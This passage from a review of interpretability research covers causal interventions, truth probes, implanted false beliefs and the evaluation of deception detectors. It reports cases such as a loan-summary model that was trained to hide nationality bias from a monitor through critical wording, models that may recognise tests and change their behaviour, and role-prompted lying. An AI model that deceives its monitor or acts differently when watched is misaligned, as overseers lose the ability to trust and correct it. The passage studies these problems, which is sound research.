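Both sides agree on the measurements, including the 4% in the MLP, which Wu and colleagues reproduced, but they disagree about what the direction is. One can also describe the MLP as containing two real signals about the names' positions that normally cancel out, and the patch as changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues discuss this description but find it implausible that nearly every such MLP would contain a cancelling pair.

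In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a result that covers both descriptions. If you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. The approximation is good when the output responds almost linearly to the change. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. With −8% for the whole MLP and 46.7% for the direction, the rest would contribute about −55%. A larger effect is therefore no evidence of a cleaner representation, though the result doesn't settle whether a signal that the network normally cancels belongs to its mechanism.

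Much of the excess comes from how researchers train the direction. Distributed alignment search usually rewards ever larger effects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way on film reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, making the effect of replacing the whole input the target, and the learned effects came close to it across fourteen models. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. By this standard, even the good direction in GPT-2's residual stream has an inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation. The comparison would not expose the illusory direction in the small network, because both patches give 5 there.

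### Activations that never occur naturally

Every natural activation of the small network has the form (x, 0, x), but the patch produced (3, 2, 1). Copying a whole activation from another input avoids this problem at the patched location, but copying only part of it combines two real activations into a third that may never occur naturally.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Both (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge, but combining the first entry of (r, 0) with the second entry of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. They then tested three common methods on language models: adding the difference between two class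 averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces. All three moved activations away from the natural ones.

Some of these shifts are harmless. For example, if later layers respond only to the sign of a value, an unusually large positive value has the same effect as an ordinary positive one. Whether a shift is harmless also depends on what the researcher wants to explain, because it may leave the final output unchanged but disrupt an intermediate step.

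One of Grant and colleagues' examples shows a harmful shift. A network has three hidden units and answers "A" if any of them is active. Natural A inputs activate either the first unit or the second, and natural B inputs activate none. Adding the difference between the class averages to a B activation changes the answer to A. For one of the two B inputs, however, it does so by activating only the third unit, which no natural input activates. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gives A in some contexts and a third answer, C, in others, so testing only the contexts that give A would not reveal the problem.

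As a remedy, Grant and colleagues test a penalty on unnatural activations. If an intervention should produce a plural subject in a present-tense sentence, for example, they average the activations of real sentences with those properties and penalise the patched activation's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on the penalty made patched activations more natural without reducing interchange intervention accuracy.

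On a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues trained the map from activations to concepts on a version of this penalty alone. The distance between the distributions of natural and patched activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. These maps also worked better on classes left out of training. Across the maps they trained, larger distances went with lower accuracy on such classes, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. But the penalty does not distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, and they warn that smaller shifts can still activate hidden pathways.

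### Matching any network to any algorithm

All these tests look for a concept along directions in the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without that restriction. They allow any invertible function that translates a layer's activation into a new list of numbers. The researcher assigns blocks of this list to the variables of an algorithm, swaps a block between two inputs and translates the result back into an activation. They prove that some such function makes every swap produce the output that the algorithm predicts, under five assumptions:

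1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the correct output for the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since each activation identifies its input, the function can in effect look up the input and compute what the algorithm would do. Since every output is reachable, it can then choose an activation that leads to the required one. For a network that adds three digits, one function would match the network to an algorithm that computes x + y and then adds z, and another would match it to an algorithm that computes y + z and then adds x. Both matches would be perfect, whatever the network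 actually does. This is Newman's objection in a causal setting. If the relation can be anything, we learn little about the network by finding one.

The theorem only shows that such functions exist, but in experiments Sutter and colleagues could often learn them. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, so A, A, B, B counts as a match and A, A, B, C does not. With a non-linear map, an algorithm for this task reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on networks with random weights. Another algorithm completes a sentence with the right name. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learn to do this, yet non-linear maps could still match the algorithm to them. On randomly initialised Pythia models of every size, the match was perfect. These networks violate the fifth assumption, so the ability to do the task must have come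 from the map. One algorithm, which copies the first object, stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small to learn it.

Linear maps are too simple for the proof to apply. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But testing only linear maps assumes that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts are not encoded that way. If the test fails, either the algorithm or the assumption may be wrong. In the task with two pairs, for example, linear maps did much worse in the third layer, which suggested that the two equalities were no longer there. Non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, but the network may still have represented the equalities in another form, or the maps may have computed them.

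The same test cannot justify assuming linearity. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to trust the linear results but cannot give a formal reason. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so these maps too may learn some of the task. Linearity does not rule out the subspace illusion either, since the direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a more relaxed view. It compares the theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose definition, physical systems implement computations far too easily. It accepts that an unrestricted match counts as implementation in a minimal sense, because the match gives control over the network's outputs, but it denies that every such match explains much. A good explanation should also predict what the network will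 do on inputs nobody has tried, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Even a sound intervention supports only some kinds of claim. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example.

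| Level | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activation predict whether the model refuses? | The accuracy of a probe |
| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | Patching, deletion or steering over a set of prompts |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular request, which it answered, if the activation had been different? | An intervention on that run, and a causal model of what stays fixed |

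Evidence for a weak claim about a probe does not establish a stronger one. If a probe predicts refusal from an activation, then refusal is decodable from that activation, but the activation may not affect refusal, because an earlier layer could influence both. If adding a vector to the activation makes refusals more common, researchers have found a way to control refusal. This doesn't show that the vector is the variable the model normally uses for refusal, because it may mix several concepts or act through a pathway that is normally inactive. It also doesn't show that the model needs that direction to refuse, since other pathways may have the same effect.

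Joshi and colleagues classify patching and distributed alignment search as interventional methods, although researchers often describe their results as counterfactual. They hold that a counterfactual claim requires inferring what produced this particular run, changing one variable, and recomputing the output with everything else held fixed. This seems too strict for claims about activations. A neural network is a causal model whose equations are all available, so if it involves no randomness, rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed shows what the output would have been. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in language models.

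The requirement is more reasonable for claims about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful. A researcher testing this claim can set an activation to any value, but choosing the right one requires a hypothesis about how the model represents harmfulness, so the answer is only as reliable as that hypothesis.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the level of evidence behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports. In a typical example, a paper uses patching and then says it has found "the circuit" for a behaviour, as if there could be no other. Treating such phrases as mere convention lowers the figure to 47%. Language models did most of the classification and agreed only moderately with one another, so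 the estimate is rough. It also measures how readers might interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

### What a causal test has to add

Researchers can make a causal test more informative by deciding which kinds of map to allow before they run it. If they keep adding layers to a map until it matches, they learn more about the map than about the network. Running the same search on copies of the network with random weights shows how much of the match the map can produce by itself. Researchers also need to justify the restriction, for example with evidence that the next layer reads the activation the way the map does.

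The test should then use interventions on inputs left out of the map's training. The non-linear maps that matched the name-completion algorithm so well failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on new names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the example of a child who can judge whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, are alike. If the child does this by comparing two judgements of sameness, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. For a language model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers, one might train the map on prices in Canadian dollars and test it on prices in Turkish lira.

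The illusory direction in GPT-2, however, also worked with new names and sentences, so testing it on new inputs would not have exposed it. A more specific prediction did. If the MLP normally carried the position of the names to the output, copying its whole activation should have weakened the model's preference for the correct name, but this slightly strengthened the preference. The direction in the residual stream met stricter predictions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 wrote to it, as expected, and it resembled the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

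The most useful predictions are those that would be false under a competing explanation. In Jayabahu's game, the model tells allies the secret bit and tells rivals the opposite. A patch that merely pushes the model towards saying "1" would pass a test on allies but fail one on rivals, where changing the model's representation of the bit to 1 should make it say "0".

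## Telling the network's errors from the probe's

Suppose a truth probe scores "The capital of Australia is Sydney" at 0.95. The capital is Canberra, so either the probe has misread the activation (for example, because it responds to famous cities) or it has correctly read the network's false belief. Someone who checks the probe against an atlas will record a probe error in both cases.

If the probe misreads the network, the probe needs improving. But if the network has learned something false about Australia, retraining the probe to score the sentence as false makes the probe worse at measuring what the network represents as true. A lie detector, for instance, has to measure that, because a network that repeats a mistake it has learned isn't lying.

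### A dog, or a horse in bad light

Philosophers of mind have a version of this puzzle without probes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes it from Jerry Fodor, who published it in 1987. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and we conclude that it represents dogs. One evening, a horse in poor light triggers the same state. We would like to say that the person has mistaken the horse for a dog. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the horse fits that description. The same reasoning would turn every error into a correct judgement about something more complicated. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the logician's term for an "or" statement.

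The same ambiguity arises for the truth probe. The direction it reads is high for true sentences and for the false sentence about Sydney. The direction could represent truth, with the network making an error about Australia, or it could represent "true or widely believed", with no error. Correlations between the probe's score and facts about the world fit both descriptions equally well.

The most influential answer is that a state's content depends on its function. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability, illustrates this with the heart. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because the pumping, not the noise, helped our ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Similarly, a brain state that evolved to indicate dogs malfunctions when a horse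 triggers it.

Neural networks did not evolve, so this answer needs adjusting. Landau and Keren discuss Swampman, an imaginary exact copy of a human being that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the original theory his thoughts are not about anything. The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that functions can also come from learning, so Swampman's states would acquire content once he had interacted with the world for a while and learned from the results. Training a network is also a form of learning, so on Shea's view we can ask which of a direction's effects training reinforced.

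What counts as an error is fairly clear for a classifier trained on pictures labelled "cat", but much less clear for a language model, because most of its training rewards predicting the next token. A speaker in the dialogue points out that a model that says something false may still be predicting text well. If many people write that Sydney is Australia's capital, a direction that gives that claim a high score may be doing what training rewarded.

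One commenter on the dialogue suggests a test that doesn't depend on history. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night will expect to see a horse when they switch on a flashlight, and will be wrong. If they had instead given even odds to brown fur and to black and white patches, we could fairly say their state meant "horse or cow". For the network, the test is whether the supposed mistake leads to the other errors we would expect from it. If the network really has Australia's capital wrong, it should also tend to place the parliament in Sydney.

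### Correcting an activation

Harding argues that a network can represent a property only if it can also misrepresent it, and that researchers can test for an error by correcting it. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activation represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, while leaving the other properties unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

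Let p be the correct distribution over labels, which here gives "noun" a probability of 1. An intervention a corrects the activation h if

KL(p‖g(a(h))) < KL(p‖g(h))

for every plausible probe g and, as in Harding's test of use, the readings of other properties stay nearly the same. If a probe's probability for "noun" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, for example, the divergence falls from 3.32 to 0.32 bits. The activation misrepresents the property if and only if such an intervention improves the output by the standard of the task. Harding distinguishes this from a network that has no information about parts of speech, which doesn't misrepresent them because it doesn't represent them at all.

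The experiment can help with the sentence about Sydney. If the network has the capital wrong, the correction should improve its answers about the Australian government. If the network represents the capital correctly and the probe misread it, those answers should already be right, so the correction can improve little. The correction should also make little difference if the network represents the capital correctly but is playing a character who has it wrong, because the value was already correct.

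This method, as with the secret bit, requires questions that would show whether the intervention merely pushes the model towards one word, here "Canberra". The result also depends on the task. If the task is to predict posts by people who think Sydney is the capital, correcting the activation makes the predictions worse, and by Harding's definition the network hasn't misrepresented anything. The method can diagnose a suspected error only if the researcher already knows the right label, so it can't find errors on questions that nobody can answer.

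### Models trained to be wrong

The two kinds of error are easier to tell apart in a network that researchers have deliberately trained to make mistakes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind, with 24 models trained to judge sums as one of two characters would. Alice adds correctly, while Bob always makes the first digit of the sum one too high, so he accepts 3 + 29 = 42 and rejects 3 + 29 = 32. The models are small by current standards, with at most 12 billion parameters.

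Mallen and Belrose trained probes on prompts that named Alice, where the model gives the correct answer. They then tested the probes on prompts that named Bob, where the model's answer and the correct answer differ. In the middle layers, the probes still followed the correct answer even though the model was about to give Bob's. In later layers, probes trained on labels often followed the model's output instead. The best method, which subtracts class means, reached an average AUROC of 0.81 on Bob's hard sums after training only on Alice's easy ones, compared with 0.89 for the models' own answers on Alice's hard sums.

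Probes trained on Bob's answers also tended to keep following Bob when the prompt named Alice, so the models seem to have computed both answers whichever character they were playing. Alice's answers are true, but that is no reason to treat them, rather than Bob's, as the network's own view, or to conclude that the model hides the right answer when it plays Bob. Mallen and Belrose doubt that a language model could keep the knowledge of every character it can imitate available all the time, so the result may depend on there being only two characters.

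A later experiment changed what the model treats as true in every context. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, chose 24 false claims, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages. *Telling FIBS* accepts training like this as one sufficient condition for belief: a model believes a claim if it predicts a body of text well and could not do so without internalising the claim.

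The training often worked. Models relied on the false claim when they wrote code for a smart oven, and they defended it through four rounds of argument with another model. Measured with linear probes, their representations of many of the false claims were also much like those of true ones. A probe that scores the claim about cakes as true in such a model is accurate about the model, because the mistake about baking is the model's own. Slocum and colleagues compared this training with instructing a model to treat the claim as true. The instructed models also used the claim in their work, but they often gave it up under pressure, and they still represented it differently from genuine knowledge. The probes therefore distinguished the trained models from the instructed ones, although both behaved alike on ordinary tasks.

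Training on 40,000 documents also makes a claim familiar, and a probe might respond to that familiarity. The least plausible claims are some evidence against this, because models trained on just as many documents about them still represented them differently from genuine knowledge. One of these claims was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model trained on it used the law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. For that model, it may be impossible to say whether a probe that scores the claim as true has made a mistake.

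### When a probe is more accurate than the model's answers

Researchers usually can't control what a model believes in this way. When a probe is right more often than the model's answers, they have to explain why. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this gap in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two now very old models. The probe was more accurate on all three of their data sets. On one, a collection of true and false claims by crowd workers, it classified 71.0% correctly for GPT-J, compared with 50.4% for the model's own answers. Some researchers had described models with this kind of gap as lying.

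Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. In cases they call confabulation, the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure. They use the word "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. These were rare except among the crowd workers' claims, where the probe also made many errors. On many other questions, the probe was unsure and the model was confidently right. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and data set. If the probe had simply read the knowledge behind the model's answers, including those answers in the average should not have improved accuracy.

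The comparison also favoured the probe because it had learned from labelled examples of the task. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on such examples, its answers scored 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points higher than the probe on two of the data sets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

More recent work has found a simpler explanation for some of these gaps. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answers YES to every question about validity and so is right exactly half the time. But it usually prefers YES to NO by a larger margin when the item is valid, and this margin ranks valid items above invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance. If the margin is 3 for a valid item and 1 for an invalid one, the model says YES to both, but a cut-off at 2 would classify both correctly. Such a model's output probabilities already contain the knowledge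 that a probe might seem to uncover.

Misconceptions are harder to explain. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares probes with methods that use only the model's outputs. On ordinary questions, the two did about equally well in Qwen2-7B. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular mistakes, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94 and the output methods between 0.44 and 0.64. According to the paper, the model confidently gives the wrong answer, so its output probabilities reflect its beliefs instead of the correct answer.

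If that is right, the more accurate probe has learned from labels to separate correct answers from popular mistakes, perhaps by how such mistakes sound, and is not reading the model's beliefs. Alternatively, the network may represent the mistake as false but repeat it because people often do. The probe would beat the output in either case, so its accuracy doesn't favour either explanation. A more informative test would be whether the model acts on the misconception in a task where it has no human-written answer to copy.

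### Four standards for a belief

Before we can say that a network has a mistaken belief, we need criteria for when it has beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation of belief should meet the four standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They don't claim that any current model meets them.

Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly true on questions where the network should know the answer. It matters because beliefs are worth attributing to a network only if they help explain its success, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. But researchers can check accuracy only on uncontroversial statements, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online. The truth probes that failed when Levinstein and Herrmann added the word "not"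 had been accurate on their original data.

Coherence requires that the probe's readings respect logic and probability, cover compound sentences, and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same score. Without coherence, there is no single way that the network takes the world to be, and so no definite view to attribute to it. But coherence alone is too weak, because arbitrary features can satisfy a logical rule perfectly, as the theorems about contrast-consistent search show.

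Uniformity requires that one method of reading beliefs work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A truth direction that pointed the opposite way for numbers would fail this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity because researchers hope to read beliefs on subjects for which they have no labels. But a superficial feature can carry over between subjects just as well as truth can. In *Rift* (2026), a probe that separated a small model's honest answers from its lies on one subject (geography, science or history) had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers, which need not change with the subject.

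The last standard, use, requires that the network rely on the representation as one would rely on a belief. Suppose a model advises people to take an umbrella in the rain. If an intervention makes it represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should start to recommend something else, such as a newspaper. If its advice doesn't change, the representation isn't guiding the advice, and it is hard to see why one should call it a belief. But many things besides beliefs affect a model's output, and it is often unclear what effect a belief should have. For example, true beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, but lead them to say opposite things.

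All four standards are matters of degree. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, but it is still useful to say they have beliefs. The uniformity of a representation can even depend on the available tools. If a network represents the truth of compound sentences in later layers than that of simple ones, no single direction will work for both, but a method that reads each kind of sentence at the appropriate layer might.

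Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for truth, since any representation of truth could assign a sentence the wrong value. They are right that error is always possible, but the four standards assess a representation as a whole. A direction could do well on all four, and it could still be unclear whether its high score for the sentence about Sydney is the network's mistake or the probe's. Harding's experiment addresses that case directly.

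### Whether beliefs have to be mostly true

The accuracy standard seems to rule out discovering a network whose beliefs are mostly false, because it counts something as a belief only if it belongs to a mostly true set. A researcher who keeps adjusting a probe until it matches the facts will also remove the errors that would be most useful to find.

Herrmann and Levinstein reply with the principle of charity, which they take mainly from the philosopher Donald Davidson. To understand someone whose language nobody else speaks, you would begin with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, and assume that the person is mostly right about them. Without that assumption, you could not connect their words to anything. You would not assume that they are right about monetary policy, and once you understood their words, you could find out that they are wrong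 about it. Accuracy is likewise required only on easy questions.

They also considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the network's training, which would allow for a network trained on misleading texts. They rejected this because nobody can say which false beliefs would be reasonable after training on most of the internet. They accept that this requirement might suit models trained on specially written data. The models with implanted beliefs about cakes are a good example.

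The reply justifies using accuracy to get started, but not preferring whichever probe is most accurate. Suppose two probes are both right about 98% of easy facts. On popular misconceptions, one is right 90% of the time and the other 40%. If the model believes most of the misconceptions, the second probe is the better guide to its beliefs, although the first would win any ordinary comparison. Accuracy on easy questions should therefore be a minimum requirement, and the choice between probes that meet it has to depend on something else, such as how well their readings explain what the model does.

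### Statements that are neither true nor false

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) lists three common mistakes in the design of truth probes. One is to force the probe to answer "true" or "false", which misreports the network when it encodes neither answer. Another is to assume that the network has learned whatever the researchers' labels say is true, although a small model, for example, may never have encountered the city of Bissau. The third is to read only the final token, which assumes that the network's classification of the statement is still encoded there.

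Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on 16 open models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Their own probe, like those that Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad tested for coherence, has a third category, "neither", for statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." It also selects which tokens to read. Existing two-way probes, even with an added rule for abstaining, confidently classified many statements about invented things as true or false. They also transferred poorly from one subject to another. The three-way probe did better on both counts.

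This is good evidence that a two-way probe's confidence does not show that the network has a view. It is less clear that the third category captures the absence of a view. Every statement in it contains made-up names, so a probe that detected unfamiliar words would do just as well, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that these statements need further validation. The new probe also has the problem with labels, because its statistical guarantee is that the categories it allows will include the researchers' label at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time, whether or not that label matches what the network knows.

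Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that networks do not represent true and false as opposites, because the directions for "true" and "false" had a cosine similarity well above −1. This doesn't follow, because the similarity can be that high even when true and false are opposites. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1). True and false are then exact opposites on the first axis. But the "true" direction has to separate true statements from both of the other kinds, and the widest margin is along (1, −1). For "false" it is along (−1, −1), which is perpendicular to the "true" direction, so the cosine similarity is 0. The measured similarities therefore suggest only that the three kinds of statement do not all lie on one line.

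To test whether the network uses each probe's direction for truth, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took unfinished sentences such as "The city of Riga is in" and pushed the activation along that direction. They measured how much more this affected the probability of the right ending than that of a random one. The effect was 0.439 standard deviations for the new probe and 0.155 for a probe built from class means. An older probe reached 0.411 even though it classified and transferred poorly, which illustrates why use alone is too weak a standard. But an unfinished sentence isn't yet true or false, as they emphasise. The effect therefore shows that the direction helps to select the right word, but not that the network uses a stored representation of whether the sentence is true.

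How researchers label such marginal statements can change how a probe classifies ordinary ones. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with one group of the other statements moved into the "true" class. One group had invented names and another came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." As a control, they used random activations. The table shows, across 16 models, how many of the probe's classifications of test statements changed.

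| Moved into the "true" class | Cities (%) | Medicines (%) | Word meanings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with invented names | 5 | 12 | 41 |
| Statements from fiction | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Random activations | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The geometry of the activations helps explain the pattern. Statements with invented names lie close to both the true and the false statements, so a boundary has to rotate a lot to group them with the true ones. Fictional statements lie further away, so a small adjustment is enough. Differences in the number of statements explain only part of the gap. For medicines, adding 1,000 statements with invented names changed 12% of the verdicts, while adding 804 fictional statements changed 1%.

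Dies and colleagues interpret the large shifts as weaknesses in how the models represent truth, but only the labels changed between the two rounds of training. The new label, "true or about something invented", is a disjunction much like Fodor's, and a probe for a different concept may well give different verdicts. The results therefore cast more doubt on the probes than on the models. With word meanings, a decision about how to label nonsense words, which researchers might make without much thought, changed two verdicts in five, so a surprising verdict there may come from the labels rather than the network.

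### How far a truth direction carries

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of uniformity. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This is encouraging for uniformity, but it also means that a probe trained on facts about the world will classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true.

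The probes did little better than chance on two further data sets, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, which concerned flattery, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had stated a different answer. They counted a switch as a lie and concluded that the probes fail to detect this kind of lying. But an expert's credentials can be a reason to change one's answer. A doctorate in mathematics, for example, is some evidence that a person is right about mathematics. If the model changed its view, a probe that scored the new answer as true would have correctly reflected that view. The researchers' conclusion therefore assumes that the model still held its first answer.

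In the other data set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then counted as lies, because they broke the instruction. A probe that followed only the truth of the statements should label this set backwards, and a probe trained on this set did score well below chance, at about 0.28, on the ordinary kinds of truth.

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the data sets together, and it did well on each of them. They take this as proof that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. The probe is general, but it probably doesn't track truth. To do well on every data set, it had to score true statements higher in most of the data and false statements higher under the instruction to be dishonest. "Honest, given what the user expects" describes this pattern better than "true".

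Ying and colleagues also isolated directions that work for only one kind of truth. When they pushed activations along these, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. So in this model, the direction that best meets the standard of uniformity does poorly on the standard of use. Someone who wants to know whether the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia would probably learn more from a direction that works only for facts about the world, even though it can't be used to learn about the model's ethics.

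## Testing a probe when nobody can write down the axioms

Logicians, mathematicians and economists have written down axioms for truth, probability and preference, but nobody has done this for most of the other concepts that researchers probe for, such as deception, harm or awareness of being tested. Simple attempts fail. Two harmless requests can be harmful when combined, since someone can split the instructions for making a poison into two requests that each look innocent. A statement and its negation can also both deceive, because a spy can mislead a trusting listener by saying something false and a suspicious one by saying the opposite, which is true.

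Awareness of being tested is harder still, because the phrase can mean several things: that a prompt comes from a test, that the model can tell this when asked, or that the model considers the possibility unprompted and acts on it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only the ability to tell tests from ordinary use when asked. A model could have this ability without ever using it, but the benchmark leaves out the tendency to consider the question, which it calls "a nascent measurement problem".

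Without axioms, nobody can write a coherence loss, and the other criteria become weaker too. Decodability depends on labels, and people who cannot define deception will label the hard cases differently. To test a probe with edits that change only a nuisance, researchers must decide what counts as a nuisance. If the target concept is whether a prompt comes from a test, lettered answer options are a nuisance, since an ordinary user might paste in a quiz. But if the target is whether the model takes the prompt for a test, adding lettered options may change that too, because they are good evidence of a test. When Devbunova put users' requests into benchmark layout, the probe flagged them as tests, which was incorrect for the first target but may have been correct for the second.

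An interchange intervention needs a high-level causal model, such as the hypothesis that a language model refuses more harmful requests when it recognises a test. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which steering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour in different directions, and another in which adding or removing remarks about being tested hardly changed their answers. If a swap that should make a model aware leaves its refusals unchanged, the probe may track something other than awareness, or the model may be aware and behave the same.

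### Labels for deception

Labelled examples are the usual substitute for axioms. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins et al., 2026) uses them to define ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. A language model writes pairs of short texts that follow the same template, one with the concept and one without. The same model then labels each text, using a prompt that the researchers refine until the model correctly labels over 90% of at least 360 hand-labelled examples. One pair for ambition contrasts "I aim to reach a million followers this year" with "I need the followers to see this". The template controls the sentence structure, but a probe could still learn that words like "aim" signal ambition. The second text may also be a poor negative example, because somebody who needs followers to see a post may well be ambitious.

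Labels define a concept only for cases that somebody can label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack even a reliable starting set of labelled examples for deception by language models. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum than the poker player.

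One can sometimes distinguish a plan to deceive from a learned habit by changing what the target seems to believe. If a dog whines at the door to get into the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Other cases need more investigation. Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against some nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of those nationalities in more critical language. The summaries alone don't show whether it was planning to fool the monitor or following a habit that training had rewarded.

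Many data sets prompt a model to deceive by giving it a role. In one, the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with fiction that even described the agent's posture. Under the data set's rules, the agent's false assurance would count as dishonest, but a novelist who writes a lie for a character isn't deceiving the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of whoever wrote such a prompt, it often answered AI safety researcher or engineer, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

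A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. If the prompt had changed its belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. By contrast, after prompts like the secret agent's, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

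Labeling a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive gives clearer labels. But it also labels every unstated deception as honest, so the data cannot distinguish a probe for deceiving from a probe for writing about it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a design from earlier work that avoids written reasoning. Both examples in a training pair contain the same true statement, cut off five words before its end. The system prompt before it calls the assistant honest in one example and deceptive in the other. The probe reads only the statement, which is identical in both, so the labels can reflect only the system prompt, and the probe may track having been told to deceive.

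Smith and colleagues argue that without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, nobody can find out whether probes trained on such data fail on it. They do not predict that the probes will fail.

### Platitudes about lying

The Ramsey–Lewis method does not need exact axioms, because a term can name whatever makes most of a theory true. The theory can consist of platitudes, claims that anyone who understands the word would accept. Three platitudes about lying are that liars say something, that they disbelieve it, and that they mean to mislead. To test a "lie probe" against them, one would collect cases that each break only one platitude.

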